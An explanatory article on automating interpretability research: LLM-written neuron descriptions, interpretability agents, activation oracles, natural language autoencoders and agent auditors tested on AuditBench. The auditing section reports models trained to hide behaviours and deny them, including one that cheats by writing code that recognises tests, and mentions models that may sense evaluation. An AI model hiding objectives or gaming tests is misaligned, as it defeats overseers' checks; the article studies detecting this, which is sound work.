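| Check the label on a neuron or feature | Statistics and experimental design | Testing it on one kind of text, or without a random network for comparison |
| Check a J-lens result | Linear algebra and calculus | Treating a missing word as evidence of a missing idea |
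| Interpret pictures of what activates a unit | No technical training | Mistaking confidence for understanding |
| Learn a skill from a model | Expertise in the subject, such as chess | Crediting a concept for improvement that came from practice |
| Audit a model for hidden problems | Knowledge of the model's use and of how often each tool fails | Treating an unsuccessful search as proof of safety |

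## Can AI systems do the interpreting?

At one minute per neuron, labelling the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B by hand would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. The field is also short of people who can design a good experiment and judge its result. An AI system that works quickly and cheaply saves time, but it makes up for missing expertise only if its conclusions are reliable or a non-expert can tell when they aren't.

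### Writing and scoring descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made an early attempt at automation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation marked at each token, and asked it for a short description of what activates the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, a step called *simulation*. The description's score depends on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

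Here are invented numbers for a neuron that responds strongly to "Paris" and weakly to "May":

| | We | flew | to | Paris | in | May | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Predicted from "capitalised words" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.60 |

To score "names of cities", we subtract each row's average from its entries, multiply the two rows token by token, and add the products, which gives 70. We then divide by √(66 × 83.3), which reflects how much each row varies, to get 0.94. Missing the response to "May" lowers the score very little, so if this neuron also detects months, a description that leaves them out can still score above 0.9.

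The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. More capable models wrote better descriptions, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. Cammarata, who had the original idea, now says that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

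A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the descriptions with the best scores. Only 64% of the texts that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions missed half of the texts that activated it. The audit also found little evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied.

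The cost of this kind of labelling is proportional to the number of items. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one model or $8,500 with another, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a full set of autoencoders for a model like Llama 3.1 405B could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features. At EleutherAI's rates, a billion descriptions would cost between about $0.9 million and $5.7 million, which a large company could afford. But these descriptions would not explain the connections between features, and doubling the number of features quadruples the number of possible pairs.

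### Agents that run experiments

Research agents are language models that, besides writing descriptions from examples, can write code, run experiments on a network, and revise their ideas when the results contradict them.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents on 84 small transformers whose workings were already known. Other researchers had made these networks by compiling short programs, such as one that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", into transformers. They then retrained the networks to have more natural weights while keeping each part's job the same. The agents received each network's circuit and had to explain its parts, of which there were 163 across all the networks. For each part, an agent made observations, proposed a role, tested it by intervening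 on the network, and tried again if the test failed.

| Model behind the agent | Parts put in the right category | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look because there were only five categories, and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. When the agents had to describe a part's role in words, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

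The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but their tests were often poor. One agent proposed that an MLP layer recognised spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the layer, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. Performance would also drop if the layer used only the current word, so the test could not support its hypothesis.

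A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent examined the network. Khan's team also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified about 77% of them, as many as their own agent, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

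The ranking also changed on a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues asked agents to explain ten parts of Llama-3-8B linked to adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, described one correctly, because it often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Newer models will probably write better code, but ten parts of one network are too few to show how well any agent explains circuits in naturally trained models.

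### When the human answer is the answer key

Few natural circuits have known answers, so one alternative is to test whether an agent can reproduce published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six circuits that people had already explained, including the one GPT-2 Small uses to pick a name. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls for each part it studied. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step did about as well.

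One reason to distrust the agreement is that Claude may have remembered the published results. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit and what each one does. It didn't mention this while working as an agent, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so the team could easily have missed it. To see how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its performance dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was noise. The agent therefore used the evidence to some extent, but the team couldn't tell whether memory or the remaining signal in the data had kept its performance up at lower noise levels.

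The published answers may also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay's team found that, in 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token its highest attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks for a reasonable conclusion.

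### Asking a model about activations

Most tools still produce results that people need training to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Some newer tools produce plain English instead.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a copy of the model they wanted to study and put placeholder tokens in its prompt. They added the recorded activations at those positions, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the copy on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and requests to predict nearby text. For a model with 70 billion weights, training took only 90 hours on a single high-end chip.

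In one test, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen's team think oracles could suit people without deep expertise. But they warn that an oracle often guesses wrong, has not been trained to express doubt, and does not reveal the mechanism behind the behaviour.

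It can be hard to tell what an oracle's answer is based on. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, without using any information about the model's own reasoning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that this explained many apparent successes. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

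In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced these problems with better training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the later part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but might be answerable from its activations. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero.

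They also filtered out wrong answers by asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Repetition can't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time, and such mistakes do occur. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles given extra training on a concept failed to name it when it was present in the activations, and were usually confident in their wrong answers.

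*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a *natural language autoencoder*, which doesn't need prepared questions. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the real ones.

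These texts helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. The texts also contain false statements. A text about a passage on a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and don't rely on individual details.

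### Agents as auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game like Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this advantage to compare tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

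With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by using a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Interpretability tools helped modestly on some of the easier models, but on the hardest group no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. A steering vector meant to make models honest reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because it made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

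Some failures came from the agent, not the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the tests. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the same kind of tool raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one to eight of 16 runs, because the agent followed up its clues. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can provide good evidence without making the agent that uses it more successful. A human expert might have recognised the programming clue, so an agent with an expert's tools may still interpret the results less well than the expert would.

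### Why mathematics is easier to check

AI systems already do expert work in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

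People had to confirm that the theorem's formal statement meant what it should, but they didn't have to read the 17 million lines or trust Claude, because a program checked the proof. Explanations of networks usually can't be checked this way. "This neuron detects Colorado", for example, isn't a formal statement, so no program can prove it. Compact proofs of accuracy are an exception, but only for very small networks. This difference between the fields suggests that AI progress in mathematics may not carry over to interpretability at the same rate, though nobody has measured this.

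Researchers therefore rely on weaker tests. They commonly check whether a description predicts a neuron's activations on new text. This catches descriptions that fitted the original examples by chance, but it can't show what function the neuron serves in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations.

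Rebuilding an activation from a description has a similar weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the first model always wrote "Tuesday" for activations about Texas. The second could learn this code and rebuild the activation perfectly from a false description. Fraser-Taliente's team first train both models on real summaries and penalise the first model for straying too far from that style. This makes such codes less likely, but the reconstruction score can't rule them out.

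Interventions give stronger evidence because they test the explanation against the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the activation influenced the rhyme, though the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

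Researchers can't always tell from an intervention how to label what it changed. The same team found activations that seemed to represent Claude's belief that it was being tested, and these appeared less often when the team made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might represent artificial-looking prompts instead, which would give the same result. To distinguish the belief from the artificial look, researchers would need cases where one occurs without the other, such as a real user's message that happens to look artificial.

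Researchers can mark an explanation right or wrong when the answer has been planted, as in the 84 small circuits and the 56 audited models. But success on planted problems may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri's team warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, so natural faults may be harder to find.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no answer key. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and see whether the model's output changes. In four of the five tasks where they compared this test with human experts' groupings of heads, groupings that did better on the test clearly tended to agree more with the experts'. The test can support the claim that two heads do the same job, but it doesn't show what that job is.

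### Cheaper explanations, or a second model to trust?

Cammarata thinks agents make it practical to study neurons directly, with experiments run "at agentic scale". The agent-written descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested are a step in this direction. If a careful investigation cost a dollar per neuron, covering Qwen3-32B would cost about $1.6 million, and no realistic number of human researchers could do the same work.

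Šekrst and Geld object that an unverified explanation brings back the problem interpretability was supposed to solve. People study a model's activations because they can't simply believe what it writes about itself. An activation oracle's answer is also text written by a language model, and in both methods above that model began as a copy of the one being studied. If nobody can check the answer, people have to trust a second model instead of the first.

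This objection applies much more strongly to oracles than to agents that intervene on a network. Such an agent leaves behind its code, prediction and results, so another team can rerun the experiment without trusting the agent. An oracle's answer comes with no such record, so it is safer to treat it as a suggestion for an experiment, as Anthropic did when the model answered in Russian.

People can also check a random sample of the descriptions. If experts examined 100 for Qwen3-32B's neurons and found five wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between about 2% and 11%. But they still wouldn't know which of the unchecked descriptions were wrong. If a single neuron controlled a dangerous behaviour, the sample would have about a one in 16,000 chance of including it.

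Checking still depends on expertise, even when the experiments are automatic. Rerunning the spam agent's code would show whether performance dropped, but it would take someone who understands the network to notice that the drop was not evidence about earlier words.
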